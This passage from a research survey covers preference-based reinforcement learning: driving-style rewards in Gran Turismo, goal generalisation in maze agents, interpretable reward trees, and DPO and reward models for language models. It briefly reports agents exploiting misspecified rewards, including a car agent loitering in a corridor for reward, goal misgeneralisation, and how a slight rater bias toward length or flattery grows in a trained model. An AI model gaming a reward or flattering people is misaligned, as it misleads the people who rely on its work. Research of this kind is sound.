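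Even so, the Soft-TAC agents took on average 2.9% less time than the built-in driver in the same car, although every labelled run came from a built-in driver. The reward was also useful on Lago Maggiore, a track with more corners and changes in elevation. New agents trained there averaged 135.9 seconds with the Soft-TAC reward, 136.3 with the default and 137.4 with the cross-entropy reward.

### Preferences for aggressive and timid driving

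The software learned two weights for driving style, one for a collision feature and one for an overtaking feature. The collision feature penalises contact by the square of the difference in speed between the two cars. The overtaking feature rewards the agent for gaining ground on any opponent up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and penalises it for losing ground. Both weights are 0.5 by default.

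Each agent started in last place behind 19 built-in drivers and raced for three laps. The table gives averages over all the cars, with final places numbered from 0 (first) to 19 (last):

| Preferences and reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
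| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| Default, aggressive selection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
| Default, timid selection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 17.0 |

The timid preferences had the intended effect. With no reward for overtaking and a much larger penalty for collisions, the Soft-TAC agents overtook, hit other cars and left the track significantly less often than the default agents. They also did all three less often than the cross-entropy agents, but none of those differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

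For the aggressive style, the experts wanted drivers who try to overtake and accept some contact as a result. The Soft-TAC agents trained from these preferences had 2.6 times as many collisions as the default agents and left the track about twice as often, but they overtook no more often, even though the weight on overtaking was more than five times as high. They also finished slightly further back.

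The collision weight probably explains much of this. An agent that is barely penalized for contact has little reason to avoid it, whether or not the contact helps it pass. The overtaking feature may also poorly match what the experts had in mind. An agent that starts 40 metres behind an opponent and finishes 20 metres ahead gains 60 metres, but it earns two thirds of the reward just by drawing level. Training one set of agents with only the collision weight changed, and another with only the overtaking weight changed, would separate these explanations.

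The timid result is also surprising because the timid rewards had negative TACs. Soft-TAC's was −0.27 in five of its six runs, so the reward ranked about 63% of the pairs in the opposite order to the experts. No weight could go below zero, so the software couldn't penalise overtaking, and the fixed parts of the reward may well have favoured the more aggressive races. The agents still became more timid because the new weights penalised contact more and rewarded overtaking less than before. A reward can therefore rank most pairs of recorded races the wrong way round and still move the policy in the direction the expert wants.

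### Choosing which version of the agent to test

The default agents appear twice in the table because Muslimani and colleagues selected policies differently for the two styles. An agent's driving can vary from one saved version to the next even after it stops improving, so they tested each agent regularly on a small set of cars during training. For the aggressive comparison, they discarded the slowest quarter of the saved policies and any with fewer than seven overtaking attempts. For the timid comparison, they kept the 15% with the fewest attempts. They then tested the remaining policies on all 552 cars and reported the most aggressive or most timid one.

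Every reward went through the same selection procedure, so the comparisons within each style are fair, but selection itself affects the results. With the default reward, choosing aggressive rather than timid policies raised collisions from 4.4 to 9.3 and overtaking attempts from 2.7 to 4.0, without any change in the preferences. The Soft-TAC agents differed much more, with 24.1 collisions in one style and 1.0 in the other, so selection can't account for all of that difference. It may have hidden an effect on overtaking, because every policy in the aggressive comparison had first passed a test of how often it overtook.

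The evaluation is also somewhat circular. The experts judged aggressiveness by overtaking, contact and leaving the track. The researchers chose overtaking and collisions as the features to adjust, selected the policies partly by overtaking, and then measured the same kinds of behaviour. This is a reasonable way to test whether preferences can control a known style, but it doesn't show whether the method could learn what an expert means by "aggressive" if the designer hadn't already guessed the relevant features.

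### Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper

In simpler tasks, the choice of loss made less difference. Muslimani and colleagues fitted all eight weights in Lunar Lander to the 148 human preferences from their user study. Over ten runs, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the results varied so much that the difference was not significant (adjusted p = 0.29). Some Soft-TAC agents landed safely outside the pad, which no cross-entropy agent did.

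Agents trained with the task's default reward landed on the pad every time. That reward has a TAC of only 0.62 on the same preferences, whereas every learned reward scored between 0.80 and 0.88. The rewards learned by maximising agreement with the expert's ranking therefore matched it better than the default reward did, but trained less reliable agents.

For Reacher and for Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward, they used people's ratings of videos of the robots. They turned each person's ratings into thousands of pairs and fitted neural networks rather than a few weights. Soft-TAC led to a higher average return for six of the seven people in Reacher (p = 0.055) and three of the six in Hopper (p = 0.40).

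The return often differed more between people than between loss functions. With Soft-TAC, the average return in Reacher was −13 for one person's ratings and −48 for another's. Replacing Soft-TAC with cross-entropy changed the return by less than 10 for six of the seven people and by 32 for the seventh.

### Other ways to control an agent's style

A designer can also describe the desired style in words. Ma and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes the rewards, and it produced one Gran Turismo agent that races in reverse and another that drifts around corners. The rewards it wrote for ordinary racing had much the same components each time, and adjusting the weights to match one of the best rewards raised the correlation with it to nearly 1. The agents still differed considerably in performance, which again suggests that the weights matter a lot.

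Some methods learn a style that the user can adjust later. *STAGE* (2026) uses comparisons between pairs of drives to learn a continuous score for aggressiveness, then trains a driving model that takes this score as an input.

In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a reward for each style by hand. Their agents receive the style settings as part of their input and train on many settings, so a player can change the style during a game without retraining the agent. In Gran Turismo, two of the settings are the distances the agent should keep from other cars, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. The agent receives a penalty whenever it gets closer than the set distances.

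Smaller sideways distances made the agents more aggressive. Agents that started at the back gained more places, and agents that started in front won more often because they blocked the cars behind them. Both also had more collisions. In contrast, the aggressive agents of Muslimani and colleagues collided more but gained no places. The results aren't directly comparable because the races had five cars of the same model instead of 20 cars. The two rewards also define aggression differently. The sideways-distance reward allows the agent to drive close to other cars, while the reward used by Muslimani and colleagues almost removes the penalty for hitting them.

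Adjusting a style can also produce a very different strategy. Capobianco and colleagues penalised tyre wear to make the agent drive gently, but when they made the penalty negative, so that it rewarded wear, the agent drifted. In Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the player fights animal-like machines, they increased the reward for fighting at close range. The agent relied more on its spear, and its win rate fell from nearly 100% to 40%. They also rewarded an agent for removing parts from the machines, whether it detached the parts or destroyed them. It removed about twice as many parts as agents with other styles did, mostly by firing explosives that blew off several at once.

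## Working back from the agent's behaviour to its preferences

In the racing experiments, the researchers decided in advance which behaviour to count as aggressive. A more general test is to offer a trained agent many choices, work out its preference ordering from what it chooses, and compare that ordering with the expert's.

The choices have to differ from those in training, because the agent that later ran past the coin gave no sign during training that it was pursuing the wrong goal. In this kind of goal misgeneralisation, unlike ordinary failure in a new situation, the agent still acts competently but pursues something its designer didn't intend.

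### Offering agents pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026) ran this test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* on agents that move through mazes of 8 by 8 cells. In training, each maze contained one object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

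With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible objects, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second object, which was always red or black. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. For a later analysis, they added agents whose mazes sometimes contained an extra object that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298.

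For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They added a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with every pair and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Suppose an agent reaches object A in 60 runs, object B in 20 and neither in 20. The software treats "neither" as a third competitor and compares the outcomes in pairs. A beats each of the others 75% of the time, while B and "neither" are level. The software then fits Elo scores, as in Pong, and sets the score of "neither" to zero. From these results alone, A would score about 191 and B 0.

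Such scores can describe an agent well only if its choices are reasonably consistent. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose a cross over a ring, a ring over a diamond and a diamond over a cross. To test this, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. The agents had fairly coherent orderings, although their training had never required them to choose between two rewarded objects.

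### What shaped the orderings

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the relative influence of shape and colour depended on the object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds.

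Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage. Agents trained on a greater variety of features went after more of the objects they met.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

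The order of the stages mattered when the objects shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the objects had no feature in common.

### Predicting an ordering from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict these orderings without looking at the agent, using only the list of objects it had trained on. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them:

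1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Set the ten hidden numbers, w, to a common starting value. The value of an object is v = φ · S w, where S is a table that controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects the others.
3. Convert the value of the training object into the probability that the agent reaches it, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).
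4. Adjust w repeatedly to increase p + τ h(p). The entropy h(p) is largest when p is one half, so this term keeps p below 1. Without a second object in the maze, the adjustments settle where v = 1/τ.
5. For a second stage, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new object, starting from the values of w that the first stage produced.
6. Predict the choice between objects A and B. The probabilities of reaching A, B and neither are proportional to exp v(A), exp v(B) and 1.

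The table S, the constant τ and the starting value together contain 57 adjustable numbers. The software fits them once, for all 298 agents, by comparing the predictions with the recorded choices.

The fitted numbers show how the order of training can reverse a preference. If each stage runs until the adjustments settle, they give these predictions for a choice between a blue cross and a red ring:

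| Training | Blue cross | Red ring | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 58% | 9% | 33% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 20% | 37% | 43% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 40% | 27% | 33% |

The first two agents are both rewarded for reaching a red cross at the end of training, but the simulation predicts opposite preferences. After training on the red diamond, the second agent already assigns some value to a red cross because it is red. The second stage therefore requires only about half the adjustment a new agent would need, so the agent learns less about crosses.

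Across all the agents, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Counting only the runs that reached an object lowers the figure to 79.0%, so part of the success comes from predicting when agents reach nothing. These figures come from the agents Brown and Young used for fitting, but the prediction error was almost as low on agents they held out. A model fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance.

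A version that used only the last stage did worse, at 77.3%. But a version that used both objects without their order reached 87.1%, so order explains little of the overall variation, although it matters for particular pairs of objects.

Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, all with the same algorithm and type of network. Image networks of this type are known to favour shape over colour, so the particular orderings may not carry over to other agents.

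### Applying the test to an expert's preferences

These agents had a programmed reward, and no expert compared their trajectories. The results therefore concern how training on a reward produces a policy and how that policy behaves in new situations. They don't cover the expert's labels or the reward model.

The same mazes could be used to study the whole chain from an expert's preferences to an agent's behaviour. Suppose an expert ranks a red cross above a red ring, and a red ring above a blue cross. A scripted teacher could use this ranking to label pairs of runs by the object the agent reached in each, and an agent could train on a reward model fitted to those labels. Experimenters could then offer the agent pairs of objects in new mazes, compute Elo scores for the objects from its choices, and calculate the rank correlation between those scores and the expert's ranking. The TAC makes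 a similar comparison for a reward.

They could also score the same runs with the reward model. If the reward model ranks the red ring above the blue cross but the agent goes to the blue cross, the problem arose after the reward model. If the reward model also ranks the blue cross higher, the problem arose in the reward model or before it. To see how much the order of two objects in the expert's ranking matters, they could swap them and train several agents on each version.

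### Telling preference from ability

An agent that reaches neither object may not want them, or it may be bad at mazes. The same problem arises when two agents behave differently, since one of them may simply be less skilled. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to separate these cases. They run one agent until it reaches a state where the other would choose a different action, then let each continue from there for up to ten steps. They attribute the disagreement to preference if it meets three conditions:

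- Both agents are confident in their choices. The software converts each agent's estimated action values into shares that add up to 1, and the largest share must average more than 0.8 across the two agents.
- Both agents consider the starting state about equally promising, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each agent considers the state it ends up in about as good as the other agent considers its own, again to within 0.1.

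They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane with another car in it. A cautious driver slows down and merges behind the other car, while a faster one speeds up and merges in front. Gajcin and colleagues trained a safe driver with no reward for progress along the road, then trained others that differed only in the weight on progress:

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe driver | Attributed to preference | Merges |
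|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | Behind |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | In front |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | In front |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | In front |

The strategy stayed the same when the weight rose from 0 to 1 but switched when it rose from 1 to 2. The number of disagreements alone would not have shown this, because two fully trained drivers with identical rewards still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. The method attributed none of those disagreements to preference, nor any of those between a trained driver and one that had barely trained.

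However, the method relies on each agent's own estimates of value. An unskilled driver that overestimated its future rewards could pass all three tests and appear to have different preferences. Gajcin and colleagues also chose the thresholds by hand and set the drivers' preferences through reward weights, without expert labels.

The software then summarises the difference in words, for example that one driver prefers states with lower speed and a larger steering angle than the other. Such *contrastive explanations* describe an agent by comparing it with an alternative. In a small study for *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants preferred explanations of an agent's strategy to explanations of single actions. However, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people generally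 preferred a complete description of a policy when it was no longer than the contrastive one. When the contrastive description was much shorter, there was no significant difference.

### Rewards that a person can read

Testing behaviour takes many runs. Each of Brown and Young's agents needed 27,600, which is practical in a small maze but not in most tasks. A designer can instead make the reward readable and check it for mistakes.

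In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) fit a *reward tree* to an expert's comparisons. The tree is made up of yes-or-no questions about the current step, such as whether the agent is within a certain distance of its goal. The answers lead to a leaf, which gives the reward for that step.

Sixty-two people provided comparisons for four simulated tasks. In one task, a car had to drive to a goal, but the trained agent sometimes made no attempt to reach it. The reason was visible in the tree, which gave a reward of 0.61 per step for being very close to the goal, but also 0.25 per step for staying in a narrow corridor with the goal behind the car and to one side. In one late run, the car spent all 200 steps collecting this smaller reward, for a return of about 51, compared with about 63 for a run that reached the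 goal.

The car always started facing the same way, and it reached the goal more easily when the goal lay ahead. Most successful trajectories therefore stayed in the corridor, and the reward model incorrectly treated the corridor as part of the task. Tien and colleagues' robots failed because of similar correlations, but here a person could find the error by reading the tree.

Bewley and Lecue also trained agents while one person labelled the agents' new behaviour. With about 600 labels on the first 100 Lunar Lander trajectories, the tree learned to reward low altitude regardless of speed, and the agent hit the ground too fast. When the same person spread about the same number of labels over more of the training, the tree learned to penalise fast descents, and the agent landed softly.

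Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, applied an improved version to simulated fast jets. The aim is to capture the judgement of expert pilots, but these experiments used scripted teachers, and the researchers leave tests with real experts to future work. The method builds a tree in four stages:

1. It gives each trajectory a score that fits the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
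2. It spreads each score evenly over the trajectory's steps. The reward at a leaf is the average over all the steps that end up there. If four steps come from a trajectory that averages 1 per step and one comes from a trajectory that averages −1, the leaf's reward is 0.6.
3. It repeatedly adds whichever question most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
4. It removes questions that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree.

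With 1,000 comparisons per task, agents using the trees performed somewhat worse than agents using the true reward. The typical loss, as a share of the gap between random flying and flying with the true reward, was 12% when following another jet's path, 4% when chasing a jet and 5% when landing. Agents using neural reward models lost almost nothing. On the following and landing tasks, the trees predicted more comparisons correctly than the neural models did, yet they led to worse agents.

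The best tree for the chasing task had 17 leaves. The teacher heavily penalised flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree had learned exactly that threshold. Bewley and colleagues traced the low reward at the leaf for altitudes below 50 to 30 steps in four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf for safe altitudes, the teacher had preferred the safe one. The tree had not learned from the labels that the teacher wanted the jet to stay 20 units behind its target. The smallest distance in any of its questions was 43.3.

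### Policies that a person can read

Reading an agent's reward function does not show what the agent will do. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the policy itself as a decision tree whose leaves give actions. A user compares two whole policies at a time, and the software learns how much the user cares about four properties: the reward the policy earns, the depth of the tree, its number of leaves, and either whether the policy uses a particular input or whether it takes a particular action.

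After each answer, the software updates three estimates of the user's priorities. For each estimate, it creates new policies by swapping branches between existing trees and altering some at random. It keeps the policies that the estimate favours. Before choosing the next pair to show, it discards any policy that another one beats on every property, since a comparison with such a policy would reveal little about the user's priorities.

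Milani and colleagues tested this with simulated users on CartPole and on a road with potholes to avoid. A score of 1 meant a policy suited the user as well as the best one the researchers' search could find. The policies averaged 0.99 on CartPole after 20 questions and 0.98 on the pothole task after 40. When the software created new policies only after the last question, the score on the pothole task fell to 0.72. The original policies were poor, so comparing them revealed little about which better policies the user would want.

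The user judges whole policies, so this method doesn't need to divide credit among the steps of a trajectory. But it assumes that the user's priorities are fixed and combine as a weighted sum, and that the designer has already listed every property that matters. These assumptions may not hold for real users.

### When behaviour is not enough

Many agents have neither a readable reward nor a readable policy, so an observer can only infer their preferences from their behaviour. But different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour. If an agent always takes the first of several available actions, that action may be the only one that earns a reward, or they may all earn the same, and watching the agent for longer won't show which.

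In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this example to prove a limit on what an observer can infer from an agent that is still learning. They first consider *no-regret* agents, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can do almost as well as such an agent by assuming that the agent's latest action in each state is the best one. But for any method of inferring the full reward, there is a no-regret agent for which the average error does not shrink to zero.

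They get a better result for agents that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × estimated value), where the estimates gradually approach the true values. The observer can then work backwards from how often the agent chooses each action:

value of A − value of B = (1/β) × ln(frequency of A / frequency of B)

If β is 1 and the agent chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, then A is worth 0.69 more than B and 1.79 more than C. The average error shrinks towards zero as the number of observations grows. The observer has to know β, because a β of 2 would halve these differences. The observer also has to fix a zero point separately. The bound on the error gets weaker when the agent rarely chooses some of the actions. In tasks with several states, the method recovers the long-run value of each action, not the reward for a single step.

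Even when the agent is learning, an observer can recover its whole ordering of actions only because it keeps choosing inferior actions, and chooses the worse ones less often. Similarly, an observer can infer the size of an expert's preference from occasional wrong answers, because the expert gives fewer of them when the preference is stronger.

If an agent always takes its favourite option, an experimenter can remove that option and see what the agent chooses instead. Brown and Young's pairs have this effect, because an agent's third choice among 24 objects is sometimes the better of the two on offer. The tile robot takes its detour whether the penalty for the wet tile is 3 or 7, but blocking the detour would distinguish the two penalties.

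That inference assumes the robot still chooses the route with the highest return. If it never encountered a blocked detour in training, its policy may choose a different one. The test would then show the policy's ranking of the remaining routes, which could differ from the ranking by return.

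## Evidence from language models trained on preferences

A language model is an agent too. It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, its action is the next token, and its trajectory is the whole answer. When a model uses tools, the trajectory also includes whatever the tools return, such as search results or error messages.

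A simulated robot usually starts with random behaviour, but a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and trained to imitate many good answers, before anyone compares its own answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests a polite apology and includes a draft. The other answer is "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A model could probably write either answer before preference training, so the training mostly changes how often it writes each one.

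### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers usually don't let the model maximise the fitted reward freely. They subtract a penalty that grows as the trained policy π moves away from the starting policy π₀:

objective = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of ln[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] over the answers that the trained model writes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

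For a written answer, the best policy under this objective has a simple formula, which Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, use as the starting point of their analysis:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is easier to read as a rule about two answers A and B to the same prompt:

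π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp[(reward of A − reward of B)/β]

So the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a curt reply to the student has a reward of 0, a polite one has 1 and a polite one with a draft has 2. The table shows the best policy for two different starting models:

| | Curt | Polite | Polite with draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 at the start | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
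| Model 1, β = 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| Model 1, β = 0.25 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% |
| Model 2 at the start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Model 2, β = 1 | 13.5% | 36.7% | 49.8% |
| Model 2, β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 96.4% |

With β at 0.25, model 1 usually writes a polite reply without a draft, while model 2 nearly always includes one. Both models have the same reward and penalty, and both have reached their optimum, so the preferences alone can't determine the final strategy.

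The penalty also changes which features of the reward matter. The tile robot takes the same route whether the wet tile subtracts 3 or 30 from its reward, but a language model trained with the penalty gives each answer with a probability that depends on the gaps between rewards, even though the model's own choices are the only source of randomness. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect, because the gaps stay the same.

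The formula must be applied more carefully when an agent uses tools. The agent can make a search more or less likely, but it can't make the search engine return a better result. As with the self-driving car, the outcome depends partly on chance, and reweighting whole trajectories by their reward would assume that the agent can control that chance.

### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which dates from 2023, turns the formula around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then the reward must equal β ln[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] plus a constant for each prompt. The software can therefore skip the reward model, put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjust the policy directly. If the expert prefers A to B, the loss is

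loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). With enough labels, and if the expert's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO aims at the same policy as the standard method does with the same β. The standard method gets there through a fitted reward, so it also inherits that reward's errors.

The loss depends on how far each probability has moved from its starting value, not directly on which answer is now more likely. Suppose the starting model writes the preferred answer, A, 1% of the time and the rejected answer, B, 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If training raises A to 2% and lowers B to 5%, the loss falls to 0.626, but the model still writes B more often than A. The two answers become equally likely only when the loss falls to 0.585.

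If every label for a pair favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the two answers move apart, and β does not limit how far apart they get. Preference datasets usually contain only one label for each pair, so the result can depend on when training stops.

### Does the model rank answers as the labels do?

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the most direct comparison between a set of preferences and the policies trained on such data. It measures *ranking accuracy*, the share of labelled pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. Most of the leading preference-trained models of the time scored below 60% on common datasets. Without ties, an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a TAC of 0.2.

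Some errors would remain even after perfect training. If the starting model favours B by ten to one and people prefer A 75% of the time, then with β at 1 the best policy still favours B by about 3.3 to 1. But the researchers calculated the accuracy that perfect training would produce, and real models fell well short of it. They attribute this gap to the DPO loss, which rarely corrects even mild ranking errors in the starting model and can fall, as in the example above, while the ranking stays wrong.

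A model with low ranking accuracy may still write good answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers tend to have much lower probabilities than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of 50 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, and one of 100 tokens about 1 in 5 billion. Unless the measure corrects for length, a model can therefore fail on a pair because people preferred the longer answer. The model may also be very unlikely to write either answer in a pair.

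Developers more often report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. Ranking accuracy correlated strongly with win rate while a model was close to its starting point. Once a model has moved further away, ranking accuracy is a less reliable guide to what people will think of its answers.

### The same training on five sets of preferences

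Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, held the training method fixed and changed the preferences. They trained two models with DPO on each of five public datasets. The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, had already learned from the same demonstrations. The table gives the average score on 14 tests, along with scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and ARC-C, a set of school science questions:

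| Preference dataset | Llama: average | Llama: HumanEval | Llama: ARC-C | Qwen: average | Qwen: HumanEval | Qwen: ARC-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 72.7 | 59.2 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 67.2 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 80.5 | 60.3 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 | 58.4 | 76.1 | 60.3 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 59.6 |
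| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 58.1 | 84.5 | 59.6 |

Training on the programming preferences raised Llama's and Qwen's programming scores by about 12 points each. It also lowered Llama's science score by 10 points but barely changed Qwen's. The labels and algorithm were the same for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves or from chance in training.

These results show that the choice of dataset matters, but they can't show which preferences were responsible. The datasets differ in size, in their prompts, and in who or what chose the better answer. For example, 29% of ORPO's prompts and 17% of TuluDPO's involve mathematics. The test scores measure ability, so two models with the same average could still have quite different manners or give different advice.

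Djuhera and colleagues then checked the labels with a separate reward model, whose rankings matched only 70–80% of the labels in four of the datasets. Some of the disagreements probably involve nearly identical answers, and the reward model also makes errors. The labels in the programming dataset were more consistent, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. The researchers also built a new dataset, UltraMix, by selecting from all five datasets and discarding weak prompts and doubtful pairs. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and models trained on it did better on the main tests. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone was not enough.

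### Which comparisons move the policy

Some prompts contribute very little to preference training, however carefully people label the responses. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, compare "Are you an AI assistant?" with a request for help hacking a computer. A model will answer the first question much the same way every time. Its answers to the hacking request may range from a refusal to detailed instructions, so people will have strong preferences among them.

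They measure this by drawing two answers at random, predicting the probability that the first is preferred, and calculating the variance of that probability over many draws. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are good and half are bad. If people prefer a good answer to a bad one 90% of the time, the variance is 0.08. If they prefer it only 52% of the time, the variance is 0.0002. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update for a prompt is at most

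constant × (preference variance)^(1/3)

so the limit for the second prompt is about a seventh of the limit for the first. This is an upper bound, and a high variance doesn't guarantee a large update or a useful one.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, and it did better than one trained on the full dataset. They describe the labels as human annotations, but Djuhera and colleagues say UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so it's unclear whether this result concerns people's preferences. The selection also relies on a reward model, which adds another set of judgements before anyone chooses an answer.

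Han and colleagues study which pairs of answers to label for a given prompt. Generating 20 answers takes little effort, but labeling all 190 pairs takes a lot. They treat the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem and prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy will fall short of the best one. The choice of pairs affects both bounds only through a matrix that measures how precisely the labels determine each of the policy's parameters. The best pairs reduce uncertainty about the parameters that most influence the objective.

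For the same number of labels, the selected pairs led to better policies than pairs chosen by common methods, both in simulations and with real language models. The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the best policy. Under those assumptions, two developers could buy the same number of answers from the same expert and still get policies of different quality because they asked about different pairs.

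### When a more accurate reward model teaches worse

The formula for the best policy describes the end point of training but not how long training takes to reach it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies how long the true reward takes to rise by a given amount. The paper proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to most of the answers the starting model writes, both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly. Because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, the true reward can rise more slowly with a more accurate reward model than with a less accurate one.

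Suppose a model writes answer A half the time and answer B half the time, where A is better, and hardly ever writes C or D. One reward model ranks all four answers correctly but scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.50. Another scores A at 1 and B at 0 but ranks C and D in the wrong order. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, the push toward an answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. The push toward A is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 with the accurate reward model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 100 times as large, with the inaccurate one.

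A developer could multiply the accurate model's scores by 100, but this would also weaken the penalty, since it has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by 100. Some training algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their spread. In this small example, that would make training equally fast with either reward model, so the practical size of the effect depends on the algorithm.

The paper also proves that different starting models can need different reward models. A reward model that only detects spelling mistakes will quickly improve a model that makes many of them. It can't improve a model that already spells perfectly, because all of that model's answers get the same score. Ranking reward models by accuracy alone can therefore be misleading. Shang and colleagues' finding that some reward errors help training also supports this conclusion.

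### How a slight preference for length grows

By the same formulas, a small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives the longer answer about 0.2 more reward (ln(0.55/0.45)).

The policy then depends on the penalty and the starting model. If the starting model writes the long version half the time and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model writes it 88% of the time. With β at 0.05 it does so 98% of the time, and with β at 1, 55% of the time, the same as in the labels. If the starting model writes the long version 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model writes it 45% of the time.

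The reward model may also extend the bias to lengths that nobody compared. If it has learned to add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, an answer with 500 extra words scores 1 point higher than a short one. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the longer answer's odds relative to the short one by about 22,000, so if it was originally 10,000 times rarer, it becomes more than twice as common. This is much like what made the Reacher arm spin, except that here the penalty can stop it if β is large enough. A slight preference for flattery would grow in the same way.

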